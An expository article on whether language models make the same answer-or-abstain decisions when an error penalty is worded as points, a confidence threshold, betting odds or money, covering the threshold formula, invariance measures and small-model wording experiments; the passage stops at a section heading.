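# Language model abstention under equivalent descriptions of the same error penalty

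## Why the wording of an error penalty should not matter

A language model abstains when it declines to answer a question it could have attempted, for example by replying "I don't know". Abstaining is useful when wrong answers do harm, and one way to encourage it is to state a penalty for errors in the prompt. The penalty can be expressed as lost points, a minimum level of confidence, betting odds, or a sum of money. If these descriptions amount to the same stakes, a model that weighs its chance of being right against those stakes should answer the same questions under each of them.

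Suppose a model gets the trivia question "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" in two separate conversations. One includes the instruction "wrong answers lose 3 points", and the other includes "answer only if you are more than 75% sure". A correct answer earns 1 point, and "I don't know" earns nothing. The model's best candidate is 1869, and it must decide whether to give that answer.

Whether the agent should answer depends on how likely 1869 is to be right. If the chance is 80%, then over a hundred such questions it can expect to earn 80 points for correct answers and lose 60 for wrong ones, finishing 20 points ahead of an agent that always abstains. If the chance is 70%, it can expect to earn 70 points and lose 90, so it would do better to abstain. The break-even point is 75%. An agent that wants points and is told only about the 3-point loss therefore arrives at the same rule that the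 confidence instruction states. The points instruction sets an incentive from which the agent must work out the threshold, while the confidence instruction orders it to apply that threshold. For an agent with a single probability of being right, this difference shouldn't change which questions it answers.

*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes credences as degrees of confidence in propositions. They are expressed as numbers between 0 and 1. Here the relevant proposition is "my answer is correct". An agent could be certain that the canal opened in the nineteenth century and still have a low credence that it opened in 1869.

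The error penalty is how much worse a wrong answer scores than a correct answer or an abstention, so it depends on all three payoffs. If "I don't know" also lost a point, the same 3-point deduction for a wrong answer would justify answering at any credence above 0.5.

The expected payoff of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. For the Suez question at a credence of 0.8, answering has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2 points, against 0 for abstaining. The implied threshold is the credence above which answering has the higher expected payoff, here 0.75. Two wordings are equivalent if an agent that maximizes expected payoff would make the same choice under both at every credence.

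### Where the question comes from

Practical interest in this question began with grading. Most tests of language models award a point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best choice under this scheme, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer, because some guess always has a chance of earning the point and "I don't know" has none. If two models differ only in that one admits when it is unsure and the other guesses, the guesser gets the higher score. Of ten widely used benchmarks that they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, which grades replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale and might give partial credit. They argue that because developers tune their models to do well on such tests, the tests help to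 sustain hallucination, the confident statement of plausible falsehoods.

Kalai and colleagues list human exams that penalize errors or once did, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) traces the rule of answering only when confidence exceeds a threshold set by the penalty to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on optimal rejection. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the penalty. Evaluators had mostly applied penalties only during scoring, so models could not take them into account. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores better if the penalty is large and a bold one scores better if it is small, so no model is best for every penalty unless it is always right. When the prompt states the penalty, one model can be best for every penalty by adjusting how readily it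 answers.

When the penalty is stated, the evaluator also doesn't have to argue about how bad errors are. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) observe that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. OpenAI's published specification for its models ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. This ranking doesn't set how confident a model should be before it answers, so a model could follow it and still answer at 10% confidence or refuse at 95%. Stating the scores removes the ambiguity. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues call a question that comes with its scoring rule an "open rubric" question.

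The proposal's wording changed between the preprint and the article. The 2025 version adds a sentence to each question that tells the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, since mistakes lose t/(1 − t) points, correct answers earn 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. The deduction is 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at 90%. The preprint prints a deduction of 2 for 75%, but its own formula gives 3. The 2026 case study instead gives credit for abstaining. A correct answer still earns 1, but a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns t, which is 0.75 at the 75% threshold.

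Kalai and colleagues call the deduction and the credit "strategically equivalent", and they chose the credit because its incentive is easier to grasp. If abstaining earns 75% credit, one should answer when more than 75% sure, a threshold the rule states directly. With a 3-point deduction for errors, the reader has to calculate that threshold.

That is a sensible reason, but the choice of wording is only a matter of convenience if models behave the same way under both rubrics. If a model behaves differently, its score partly reflects the evaluator's phrasing, and two laboratories that adopt equivalent rules could publish numbers that aren't comparable. The preprint's sentence also states the threshold alongside the deduction, and the template from the *Nature* article, as Moon reproduces it, states the threshold alongside the credit. A model could follow the threshold and ignore the payoffs,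 or the reverse, and its score under the combined wording wouldn't show which it had done.

### Calibration, responsiveness and invariance

A model that abstains well should get several distinct things right. One is calibration, which concerns the probabilities it assigns to its own answers. In the standard definition, which Kalai and colleagues take from the statistician A. P. Dawid, a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and so on for every number. Similarly, a model is calibrated if about 30% of the answers it gives a 30% probability are correct, and likewise for every other probability.

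Calibration doesn't determine how a model uses its credences. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that answers every question wrongly, with 0% confidence each time. Its calibration error is zero, but it always hallucinates. Calibration doesn't guarantee useful credences either. A model that assigns 0.6 to all its answers and is right 60% of the time is calibrated, but it can't use those credences to identify which answers to withhold.

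A model's decisions are responsive if they change when the stakes change. An agent with a credence of 0.8 in its Suez answer should give it when an error loses 3 points and abstain when an error loses 9, because the implied threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.9. Moon calls a policy "threshold-compliant" if it gives an answer whenever its credence in that answer is above the stated threshold, and abstains otherwise. Nobody can observe that credence directly, but if the stated threshold doesn't itself alter the model's credences, an evaluator can check two consequences of compliance. The share of questions the model answers cannot rise as the threshold rises, and the model cannot answer a question at 90% that it declines at 50%. Passing these checks is necessary but not sufficient for compliance. Moon also distinguishes responsiveness from how often a model abstains, since a prompt that offers "I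 abstain" as a permitted reply can raise the abstention rate without making the model more sensitive to the number in the rule.

A model is invariant if it makes the same decision to answer or abstain on a question under equivalent descriptions of the error penalty, apart from random variation. Models usually generate text by sampling, so the same prompt can produce an answer on one run and an abstention on the next. A fair test therefore has to compare the changes between wordings with the changes between repeated runs of a single wording. It also has to look at individual questions, because a model could abstain on 40 out of 100 questions under both the points wording and the confidence wording without abstaining on the same 40.

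A model can have almost any combination of these properties. For example, a model with perfectly calibrated credences might answer above 0.65 when the prompt mentions a loss of 3 points, and above 0.85 when it mentions being 75% sure. If raising the stakes makes the model more cautious in both cases, it is responsive under either wording. But it is not invariant, because at a credence of 0.8 it would give its Suez answer under the first instruction and withhold it under the second. A badly overconfident model can be invariant if it applies the same rule to the same inflated credences every time. A model that always abstains is also invariant, even though it is not responsive.

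The test that Kalai and colleagues propose for their scheme does not establish whether a model behaves the same way under equivalent wordings of the penalty. They define "behavioral calibration" as abstaining whenever the probability of being correct is below the stated target, and they suggest auditing it by comparing accuracy and error rates across targets. This audit changes the number but not the sentence around it, so a model could do well on it and still behave differently if the evaluator used an equivalent sentence.

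### Invariance as a principle of choice

The economist Kenneth Arrow used the logical term "extensionality" for the principle that an agent's choice should depend on the set of available options, "independently of how that set is described". Arrow (1981), in *Risk Perception in Psychology and Economics*, illustrates it with a shopper whose income doubles on the same day as all prices. Every number in the description of the shopper's budget has changed, but the shopper can afford exactly the same goods as before, and economists assume the shopper will buy the same basket.

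In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman use the term invariance for the principle that different descriptions of the same choice should be treated alike. They consider it as essential to any theory of rational choice as dominance, the rule against choosing an option that is never better than another and sometimes worse. Unlike invariance, other principles behind expected utility theory have had serious critics. Many theorists have given up the one that Tversky and Kahneman call cancellation, which tells an agent to ignore any circumstance in which all its options turn out the same. In their view, invariance is so basic that theorists seldom state it as an axiom. A model that represents a gamble as a list of payoffs and probabilities already assumes that two descriptions of the list deserve the same treatment. Tversky and Kahneman stated the principle in order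 to argue that people often violate it.

They also describe two ways an agent could satisfy it, and both apply to abstention. An agent could translate every description into one standard form before choosing. For error penalties the obvious standard form is a threshold, so the agent would turn "lose 3 points" into "above 75%". Or it could evaluate each option by its expected payoff as described, which gives the same choice under every equivalent wording. An agent that did neither might still be consistent, but only by luck or habit.

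A distinction from the psychology of framing helps clarify how much the principle demands in the case of error penalties. Jullien, in *All Frames Created Equal Are Not Identical*, takes the distinction from the psychologist Deborah Frisch. In strict framing, two problems describe exactly the same situation, as when a surgeon reports that 90 patients in 100 survive an operation or that 10 in 100 die. In loose framing, the situations differ on their face and are equivalent only under economic theory. Jullien's example is a problem from Kahneman and Tversky. In one version, a person receives 1,000 and then chooses between 500 more for certain and an even chance of 1,000 more. In the other, the person receives 2,000 and then chooses between a certain loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000. The final sums match, but someone who cares about gains and losses as such faces a different choice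 in each version.

Most of the wordings that matter for abstention are equivalent only in the loose sense. A wrong answer scores −3 points under a deduction but 0 under an abstention credit, and the confidence instruction doesn't mention points at all. A model that treats these prompts differently may therefore be responding to something that expected payoff leaves out, such as whether a score falls below zero, rather than misreading a paraphrase. The claim that the wording should not matter fully holds only for an agent that cares about nothing but expected payoff. For any other agent, it needs a further argument that the differences between the wordings are not worth caring about.

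### The connection with credence

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the standard view is that an agent's beliefs and its desires or values together completely determine what it chooses. The view has critics, but it explains why philosophers and economists have become interested in a question about prompt wording. If a model has a credence in its answer, and that credence guides its decisions, then the same credence should guide them whether the prompt describes the penalty in terms of points or confidence.

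Whether language models have credences is in dispute. Keeling and Street distinguish a mentalist reading of the term, on which credences are real psychological states that combine with an agent's preferences to cause its behavior, from a reading common in microeconomics, on which they are formal constructs that an observer derives from the agent's choices. They interpret scientists who attribute confidence to models as meaning it literally, and they find it plausible but unproven that models have such psychological states. Even if models do have them, Keeling and Street add, the usual measurements might not track them. Researchers ask the model for a percentage, count how often it repeats an answer over many runs, or read off the probability it gives to the word "true" when asked about a statement, and none of these methods involves a decision with something at stake.

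Equivalent wordings of an error penalty give a model several answer-or-abstain choices that ought to depend on the same credence. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) builds on this idea. It treats a belief as a single hidden number for each case and tests whether an observer can use that number to predict the model's responses to many different prompts, including decisions that would be equivalent for an agent maximizing expected utility. The paper starts from interpretationism, the philosophical position that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and acts on them rationally.

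If a model's decision on the Suez question changed with the wording, that would be some evidence that no single stable number determines its choices. The wording might have changed the model's credence in the answer 1869, but the model might instead have compared the same credence with a different threshold. Smolin and Wilder also warn against concluding too quickly from inconsistency that a model has no beliefs, since people also contradict themselves when descriptions change.

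## When two wordings pose the same decision

A scoring rule for questions that allow abstention has three payoffs: R for a correct answer, −B for a wrong answer and G for an abstention. In the Suez example, R is 1, B is 3 and G is 0. Two wordings can use different payoffs and still pose the same decision, because an agent that maximizes expected payoff needs only the confidence threshold above which it should answer, and many sets of payoffs imply the same threshold.

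### The threshold formula

Let p be the agent's credence that its best candidate answer is correct. Answering has an expected payoff of pR − (1 − p)B, while abstaining earns G for certain. The advantage of answering is the difference between them:

pR − (1 − p)B − G = p(R + B) − (B + G)

If a correct answer earns more than a wrong one, R + B is positive, and dividing by it keeps the direction of the inequality. Answering is therefore better exactly when

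p > (B + G) / (R + B)

The right-hand side is the implied threshold, t. For the Suez question it is (3 + 0)/(1 + 3), or 0.75.

The numerator, G + B, is how much the agent gains by abstaining instead of giving a wrong answer. If the answer would have been right, abstaining loses R − G. The gain and the loss add up to R + B, so the threshold is the gain divided by this total. If the gain is 3 and the loss is 1, the threshold is 0.75 whatever the units. The threshold lies strictly between 0 and 1 only if abstaining scores more than a wrong answer and less than a correct one. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, abstaining scores no more than a wrong answer, so the threshold is 0.

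Adding a constant k to all three payoffs does not change the threshold. R becomes R + k, G becomes G + k, and because the payoff −B becomes −B + k, B becomes B − k. The numerator, (B − k) + (G + k), still equals B + G, and the denominator, (R + k) + (B − k), still equals R + B. Multiplying every payoff by a positive number m also keeps the threshold the same, because m cancels from the numerator and denominator. A negative multiplier would give wrong answers a higher payoff than correct ones.

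The converse also holds. For any rule whose threshold t is strictly between 0 and 1, adding B to each payoff and dividing by R + B gives a payoff of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and t for an abstention. All rules with the same threshold therefore reduce to the same form, so two rules are equivalent exactly when adding a constant and multiplying by a positive number turns one into the other.

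The advantage of answering can also be written as (R + B)(p − t). Its sign depends only on whether the credence p exceeds the threshold t, but its size grows with R + B, the gap between the best and worst outcomes. The size doesn't affect the choices of an agent that always takes the better option, but it may affect those of an agent that chooses with some randomness.

### Three published scoring rules are one rule

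The *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and t for an abstention. Putting these into the formula gives (0 + t)/(1 + 0) = t.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of getting the open model Qwen3-14B to withhold unreliable answers to trivia questions. Its scoring rule looks different, giving 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. The formula gives t/((1 − t) + t), which is again t. Since R + B is 1, the expected score for answering is p − t.

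In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues award 1 point for a correct answer, deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one, and give 0 for an abstention. With R = 1 and B = t/(1 − t), R + B is 1/(1 − t), so the break-even confidence B/(R + B) is t.

Subtracting t from every payoff in the *Nature* rule gives the rule that Terven and colleagues use, and dividing the result by 1 − t gives the preprint's rule. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same schedule but starts from the penalty, deducting λ points for an error and deriving a threshold of λ/(1 + λ). Its penalties run from 0.1 to 100, giving thresholds from about 9% to 99%.

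The same decision is best under every rule, but the scores differ in size. According to Moon, a policy that averages U points per question under the deduction rule averages t + (1 − t)U under the abstention-credit rule. At a threshold of t = 0.9, any difference between two policies is therefore a tenth as large on the credit scale. In one comparison at that threshold, Moon found that one method of deciding when to abstain beat another by 0.063 on the deduction scale and 0.006 on the credit scale.

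Using abstention credits instead of deductions can change which model scores higher when an evaluator averages over several thresholds. Suppose that, with deductions, model A beats model B by 0.10 points per question at a threshold of 0.5 and trails it by 0.20 at 0.9, so on average A is 0.05 behind. With abstention credits, the same replies put A ahead by 0.05 at the lower threshold and behind by 0.02 at the higher one, so on average A leads by 0.015. The ranking reverses although neither model changed any decisions. A difference in published scores is therefore not enough to show that a model decided differently under the two wordings.

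### A threshold of 0.75 in every wording

The table applies the formula to each description of a 75% threshold. Its last column gives the advantage of answering the Suez question over abstaining at a credence of 0.8, in each wording's units.

| Wording | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention | Implied threshold | Advantage at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers lose 3 points | 1 | −3 | 0 | 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75 | 0.20 |
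| Abstaining earns 0.75 points | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75/(1 + 0) = 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Rule of Terven and colleagues | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.75/(0.25 + 0.75) = 0.75 | 0.05 |
| A bet that risks 3 to win 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Lose $3 if wrong, gain $1 if right | $1 | −$3 | $0 | 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75 | $0.20 |
| A wrong answer costs three times a withheld correct one | 0 | −3 | −1 if the withheld answer was correct, otherwise 0 | 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 | 0.20 |
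| Answer only if more than 75% sure | none stated | none stated | none stated | 0.75, by instruction | none stated |

Betting odds can be ambiguous because people quote them in both directions. Smolin and Wilder match a 33% threshold with a bet at 2:1 odds, where the bettor wins 2 for each 1 at risk and the threshold is 1/(2 + 1). Under that convention, a bet at 3:1 has a threshold of 25%, and a 75% threshold requires a bet that risks 3 to win 1. If a prompt gives the odds only as "3 to 1" and the intended threshold is 75%, a model that uses 25% would look far too bold when it had only interpreted the odds differently.

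The wording about withheld answers doesn't fit the three-payoff formula directly, because the loss from abstaining depends on whether the unspoken answer was right. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) calculates the loss for each way the facts could turn out by subtracting each option's payoff from the best payoff available. With the 3-point deduction, if 1869 is right, the best payoff is 1, so abstaining loses 1 and answering loses nothing. If 1869 is wrong, the best payoff is 0, so answering loses 3 and abstaining loses nothing. Answering therefore has the lower expected loss when 3(1 − p) is less than p, which is the same as p exceeding 3/(3 + 1).

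This step subtracts 1 from the payoffs of both answering and abstaining if the answer is right, and 0 from both if it is wrong. This preserves the difference between the two options in each case, so the decision stays the same. To score an abstention under this wording, however, the evaluator has to know which answer the model held back. Under the other payoff wordings, "I don't know" earns the same whatever that answer was.

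Yamin and colleagues use this form to write eight descriptions of each decision, including buying insurance, trading a contract and choosing between a guaranteed payment and a conditional one. They never state the threshold in the prompt. To check that each description preserves it, they recalculate the threshold from the finished text across 16,000 decision prompts. Without this check, an error in one template would be mistaken for the model's response to wording.

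The preprint misprints the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2 instead of 3. A penalty of 2 implies a threshold of 2/(1 + 2), or two thirds. At a credence of 0.7, an agent should answer if the penalty is 2, because the expected payoff is 0.7 − 0.6, or 0.1 points, but abstain if the penalty is 3, because the expected payoff is 0.7 − 0.9, or −0.2. Anyone who copied the misprint into the preprint's template would give contradictory instructions to an agent with a credence between 0.67 and 0.75, because the agent would be below the stated threshold but would still expect to gain points by answering.

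A one-point error in the penalty changes the confidence threshold for answering most when the penalty is small. Increasing the penalty from 1 to 2 raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.67, while increasing it from 9 to 10 raises the threshold only from 0.9 to 0.91.

### Where equivalence needs further assumptions

The formula takes payoffs at face value, but an extra dollar often matters less to someone who already has many. Suppose an agent has $1,000 and values its total wealth by the logarithm, a common model of this effect. If it can risk $3 to win $1, its threshold is 0.7504, almost exactly the formula's 0.75. If it can risk $300 to win $100, its threshold rises to about 0.79. Multiplying both amounts by 100 changes the agent's threshold but not the formula's, because the agent's utility isn't proportional to money. The invariance proof still applies to the agent's utilities, but not to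 the dollar amounts.

Some agents may also weigh losses more heavily than gains. If a lost point counts double, the 3-point deduction acts as a 6-point deduction, and the threshold becomes 6/7, or about 0.86. Under the abstention credit, no payoff is negative, so the same agent keeps a threshold of 0.75. Its choices would differ between the two prompts without any arithmetic error. A later section covers tests of payoff size and of gain and loss wording, which bear on whether models behave this way.

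Even points can be a poor measure of value when the goal is to reach a particular total. A student who needs one more point to pass and has one question left should guess, however unsure of the answer, because a wrong answer only lowers a score that would fail anyway. The question-by-question rule is right for an agent that wants the highest expected total and has no particular total to reach.

A prompt can also leave out a payoff needed to calculate the threshold. "Correct answers earn 1 point and wrong answers lose 3" doesn't state what "I don't know" earns. If it earns 0, the threshold is 0.75. If it loses 3 points like a wrong answer, the threshold is 0, and if it earns a quarter of a point, the threshold is about 0.81. Many readers will assume 0, but a model trained on thousands of exams where blanks score the same as mistakes might not. Yamin and colleagues tested models on prompts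 with missing payoffs by replacing the sentence that gave one or both error costs with an irrelevant one of similar length, such as how many minutes an intervention takes. These prompts don't determine a threshold, so they count a response as correct only if it reports a probability, identifies the missing cost and makes no decision. A prompt with a missing payoff can't be one of the two wordings in an invariance test unless the experimenter supplies the missing number.

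The prompt may also leave it unclear which replies earn the abstention payoff. "Possibly 1869, though I can't confirm it" could count as an answer or as an abstention. Terven and colleagues counted only the exact reply "IDK" as an abstention and treated empty or truncated replies as errors. Moon mainly used a second language model to judge whether each reply attempted an answer, and compared its judgments with a simple rule that searches the first sentence for phrases such as "not sure". Under the *Nature* template, 12.7% of replies stated an abstention in the first sentence, and another 7.7% abstained without doing so, according to the second model's judgments. For one reasoning model, the abstention rate was 20% by those judgments and 1% by the simple rule.

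Disagreements over what counts as an abstention can create a false wording effect. If one prompt draws short refusals and another draws long hedged replies, a strict coding rule will find more abstentions under the first, even if the replies to both decline to answer equally often. Specifying the same abstention phrase in both prompts reduces the problem, but adding that phrase to an existing prompt also changes its wording and may alter how often the model abstains.

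At a credence exactly equal to the threshold, answering and abstaining have the same expected payoff. Expected-utility theory permits either choice, as Helzner (2026) notes in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*. The preprint's sentence allows an answer only above the threshold, so with a 75% threshold an agent at exactly 75% should abstain, whereas the *Nature* template requires abstention only below the threshold, so the same agent may answer. Wang and colleagues treat answering as the right choice at a tie. The difference would hardly matter if credences were spread smoothly, but a model whose credences tend to be round numbers could often be at exactly 75%. Experimenters can avoid ties by using probabilities that differ from the thresholds. In one test, Moon gave the model its probability of being correct, using probabilities of 20, 40, 60, 70, 80, 85 and 95% and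 thresholds of 50, 75 and 90%.

Prompts that state both a threshold and payoffs, as the preprint and *Nature* templates do, are equivalent whenever their numbers are right. But comparing them is a weak test of invariance, because a model can follow the 75% figure in both and ignore the scoring. A stricter test compares a prompt that states only the threshold with one that states only the payoffs. Moon wrote a paraphrase that asks for an answer only above 75%, without mentioning scores, and a separate set of prompts that give penalties of 1, 3 or 4 points, without mentioning a threshold. Even then, the two kinds of prompt are equivalent only for an agent that follows the instruction in the first and tries to maximize its score in the second.

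Strict equivalence assumes that the agent always takes the better option. Helzner models less reliable agents with a softmax rule, under which the probability of choosing an option rises smoothly with its expected utility. A sensitivity parameter, α, sets how steeply it rises. When α is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as α grows, the agent comes closer to always maximizing expected utility. Choice probabilities depend on α only through its product with the difference in expected utility, so multiplying the payoffs by 4 has the same effect as multiplying α by 4.

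For an answer-or-abstain decision, that difference is (R + B)(p − t). At a credence of 0.8, it is 0.20 points under the 3-point deduction and 0.05 under the abstention credit. An agent with α equal to 10 would answer about 88% of the time under the deduction and 62% under the credit. At a credence of 0.75, it would answer half the time under both, so its threshold is the same, but its decisions are noisier under the credit. Experimenters can remove this difference in noise by rescaling the payoffs so that R + B is equal in the two prompts.

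### How to measure invariance

The simplest measure is the difference in abstention rates between two equivalent wordings, but it can miss most of what changes. Suppose a model declines 30 of 100 questions under each wording, but declines only 12 of them under both. The difference in rates is zero, even though the model declines 18 questions only under the first wording and another 18 only under the second, for a total of 36 changed decisions.

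| | Declines under second wording | Answers under second wording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines under first wording | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Answers under first wording | 18 | 52 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The flip rate, here 36%, is the share of questions that the model answers under one wording but abstains on under the other. It can never be smaller than the difference between the two abstention rates, since each flip changes the number of abstentions by only one. If the model abstained on 30 of the 100 questions at random under each wording, the two sets of abstentions would share 9 questions on average, and 42 decisions would flip. With 36 flips, the abstentions under the first wording predict those under the second only slightly better than chance.

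Running the first wording twice shows how many decisions change at random. If 10 of 100 decisions differ between the repeats and 36 differ between the two wordings, the excess of 26 needs another explanation.

It is best to repeat both wordings and average the two baselines. Suppose a model answers a question with probability q under one wording and r under the other. Two independent runs, one of each wording, disagree with probability q(1 − r) + r(1 − q). Two runs of the first wording disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), and two runs of the second with probability 2r(1 − r). Subtracting the average of these two baselines from the disagreement between wordings leaves (q − r)². The expected excess is therefore zero if the model answers each question equally often under both wordings, and positive otherwise.

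Repeating only one wording to measure the baseline can hide a real effect. If a model always answers a question under the first wording and answers half the time under the second, runs of the two wordings will disagree half the time. Repeats of the second wording also disagree half the time, so using them alone as the baseline leaves no excess disagreement. Repeats of the first wording never disagree, so the average baseline is a quarter, which leaves an excess of a quarter.

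Some experiments, including Moon's main runs, avoid sampling noise by using greedy decoding, which always takes the model's most probable next token. Repeated runs of the same prompt should then agree almost perfectly. But a flip between two wordings is less informative, because a tiny change in probability can change the decision on a question where the model was nearly undecided. A better baseline than a repeated run is a trivial edit that no one would expect to matter, such as an extra line break.

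Experimenters need a similar baseline for reported probabilities. Yamin and colleagues ask for a model's probability five times without mentioning any stakes and average the replies, then ask again alongside a decision. Even if the stakes have no influence, the later report will usually differ from that average because the model samples its replies. They resample the same prompts to estimate the typical gap from noise alone. Because noise and real change combine as squares, they subtract the squared noise from the squared gap and take the square root. With an observed average gap of 0.10 and a noise level of 0.06, the excess is 0.08, whereas simple subtraction would give 0.04. They use the noise level as a reference point and don't treat the excess as an exact measure of the real change.

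If a model keeps the same credences and is only stricter under one wording, every flip should go from answering to abstaining. In the example, 18 flips go each way. Random variation could account for about 5 in each direction, but a change in strictness alone can't explain the rest.

For a change in strictness, the most direct measure is the difference between fitted thresholds. A fitted threshold is the credence at which a model would choose each option half the time. Smolin and Wilder estimate it with a logistic curve, which for abstention takes this form:

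logit(probability of answering) = a + b × logit(credence)

The logit of a probability x is the natural logarithm of its odds, x/(1 − x), and it is 0 when x is one half. Setting the left-hand side to 0 puts the fitted threshold at the credence whose logit is −a/b. Suppose that b is 2 under both wordings, while a is −1.24 under the points wording and −3.47 under the confidence wording. The fitted thresholds are then 0.65 and 0.85, a difference of 0.20. Invariance requires the two thresholds to equal each other, but not to equal the implied threshold of 0.75.

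The slope b measures how sharply the model switches from abstaining to answering. When b is close to 0, the model's decisions barely depend on its credence, and dividing by b gives an unstable result. Moon had this problem with OLMo 2, an open model whose decisions hardly responded even when the prompt stated the probability of being correct. Fitting a threshold also requires a measure of credence. Moon supplied a number in the prompt, whereas Smolin and Wilder infer one from the model's responses to many prompts about the same case. If a wording changes the credence but the analysis assumes it stays fixed, the change will look like a shift in the threshold.

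Flips and fitted thresholds can disagree because flips depend on the questions in the test. A model with thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 under the two wordings will flip on a question where its credence is 0.75, but not on one where its credence is 0.3 or 0.95. A test of only very easy and very hard questions could therefore produce no flips even when the thresholds differ greatly. Conversely, the softmax agent described above has identical thresholds but a positive excess flip rate, because its choices are noisier under one wording.

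None of these measures shows how much expected payoff a flip loses. Wang and colleagues measure a bad decision by its regret, the expected payoff that the agent gives up by taking the worse option. Dividing regret by R + B removes the effect of the payoff scale and leaves the distance between the agent's credence and the implied threshold. If the credence is the same under both wordings and isn't exactly at the threshold, a flip means that one of the two decisions was a mistake. With a threshold of 0.75, the mistake is to answer at a credence of either 0.74 or 0.20, but the normalized regret is 0.01 in the first case and 0.55 in the second. Two models that flip on the same number of questions can therefore lose very different amounts of expected payoff.

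## Wording experiments on short-answer questions

Moon gave small open language models the same factual questions under several descriptions of one scoring rule. With the threshold fixed at 75%, the average abstention rate ranged from 9% under one prompt to 91% under another. Some of the prompts also changed which replies the models could give, so not all of this range is between equivalent descriptions of the penalty.

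### Design and grading

The experiment covered 12 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of its training. They came from four openly published recipes: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, where the last number is the size in billions of parameters. From each recipe, Moon took the model after it had learned from example replies, after further training toward preferred replies, and in its final released form. The checkpoints are not independent, because three come from each recipe and OLMo 2 and Tulu 3 share nearly the same post-training.

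For the wording comparison, Moon used 250 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 250 questions from PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure. The questions were hard for models of this size. On a set of 1,000 that included these 500, the checkpoints answered only 35% to 61% correctly when instructed never to abstain. An agent that could tell its correct answers from its wrong ones would decline many of these questions at a 75% threshold.

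Moon used greedy decoding, so each checkpoint gave one reply to each prompt. Another language model, Qwen3-30B, graded the replies using a version of the template from *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei and colleagues, 2024). Wei and colleagues grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and Moon counted "not attempted" as an abstention.

To audit the grader, Moon labeled 300 replies without seeing which model had written them or what grade they had received. A separate instance of Claude labeled the same replies, and Moon settled the eight disagreements. On the 240 replies that Moon had picked at random, the grader matched the final labels 97.1% of the time. All 240 were replies to the original wording, so the audit provides little evidence about whether the grader was equally accurate on replies to other wordings. A second grading model also agreed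 with the first about abstention on 97.5% of roughly 3,300 replies.

### Abstention rates at a 75% threshold

The table lists Moon's prompts with a short quotation from each. The original wording is the template from the *Nature* article by Kalai and colleagues, and the point-penalty wording is the sentence from their preprint with the penalty corrected to 3. The two rows with no threshold and the row with no rule serve as comparisons.

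| Prompt | Quotation | States 75% | Payoffs given | Reply phrase named | Mean abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" | yes | 0.75 for abstaining | none | 20% |
| Point penalties | "mistakes are penalized 3 points" | yes | all three, with a deduction | "I don't know" | 24% |
| Paraphrase A | "a wrong answer earns 0 points" | yes | all three, with a credit | "I don't know" | 35% |
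| Paraphrase B | "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure" | yes | none | none | 10% |
| Original plus brevity line | "Keep your reply to a few words" | yes | 0.75 for abstaining | none | 9% |
| Original plus abstention line | "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | yes | 0.75 for abstaining | "I abstain" | 91% |
| Permission line alone | "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'" | no | none | "I don't know" | 55% |
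| Abstention line alone | as above, without the rule | no | none | "I abstain" | 54% |
| No rule | the question only | no | none | none | 4% |

These averages combine recipes with very different results. Under the original wording, the final OLMo 3 checkpoint abstained on 70% of the questions, while the final checkpoints of the other three recipes abstained on 4% to 10%.

The stated threshold had much less effect than the wording. Moon had planned to test whether abstention would rise with the threshold once the prompt named abstention as a reply. With the abstention line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% instead lowered mean abstention by 0.8 percentage points. With the original wording alone, the same increase lowered it by 5.5 points.

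For comparison, Moon calculated how often a model would answer the same questions under a simple external rule. The rule uses P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct, adjusted to match how often the answers were correct. If the model answered only when this adjusted probability exceeded the threshold, it would answer 46% of the questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. Abstention would therefore rise by 42 percentage points from the lowest threshold to the highest.

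With the abstention line and a 50% threshold, abstention was already at 93%, which left it little room to rise. It had plenty of room to rise with the original wording, but it fell. Moon also tested eight other open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Four of them abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the abstention line, and raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their rates by at most 3.4 points.

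### Why one added line had such a large effect

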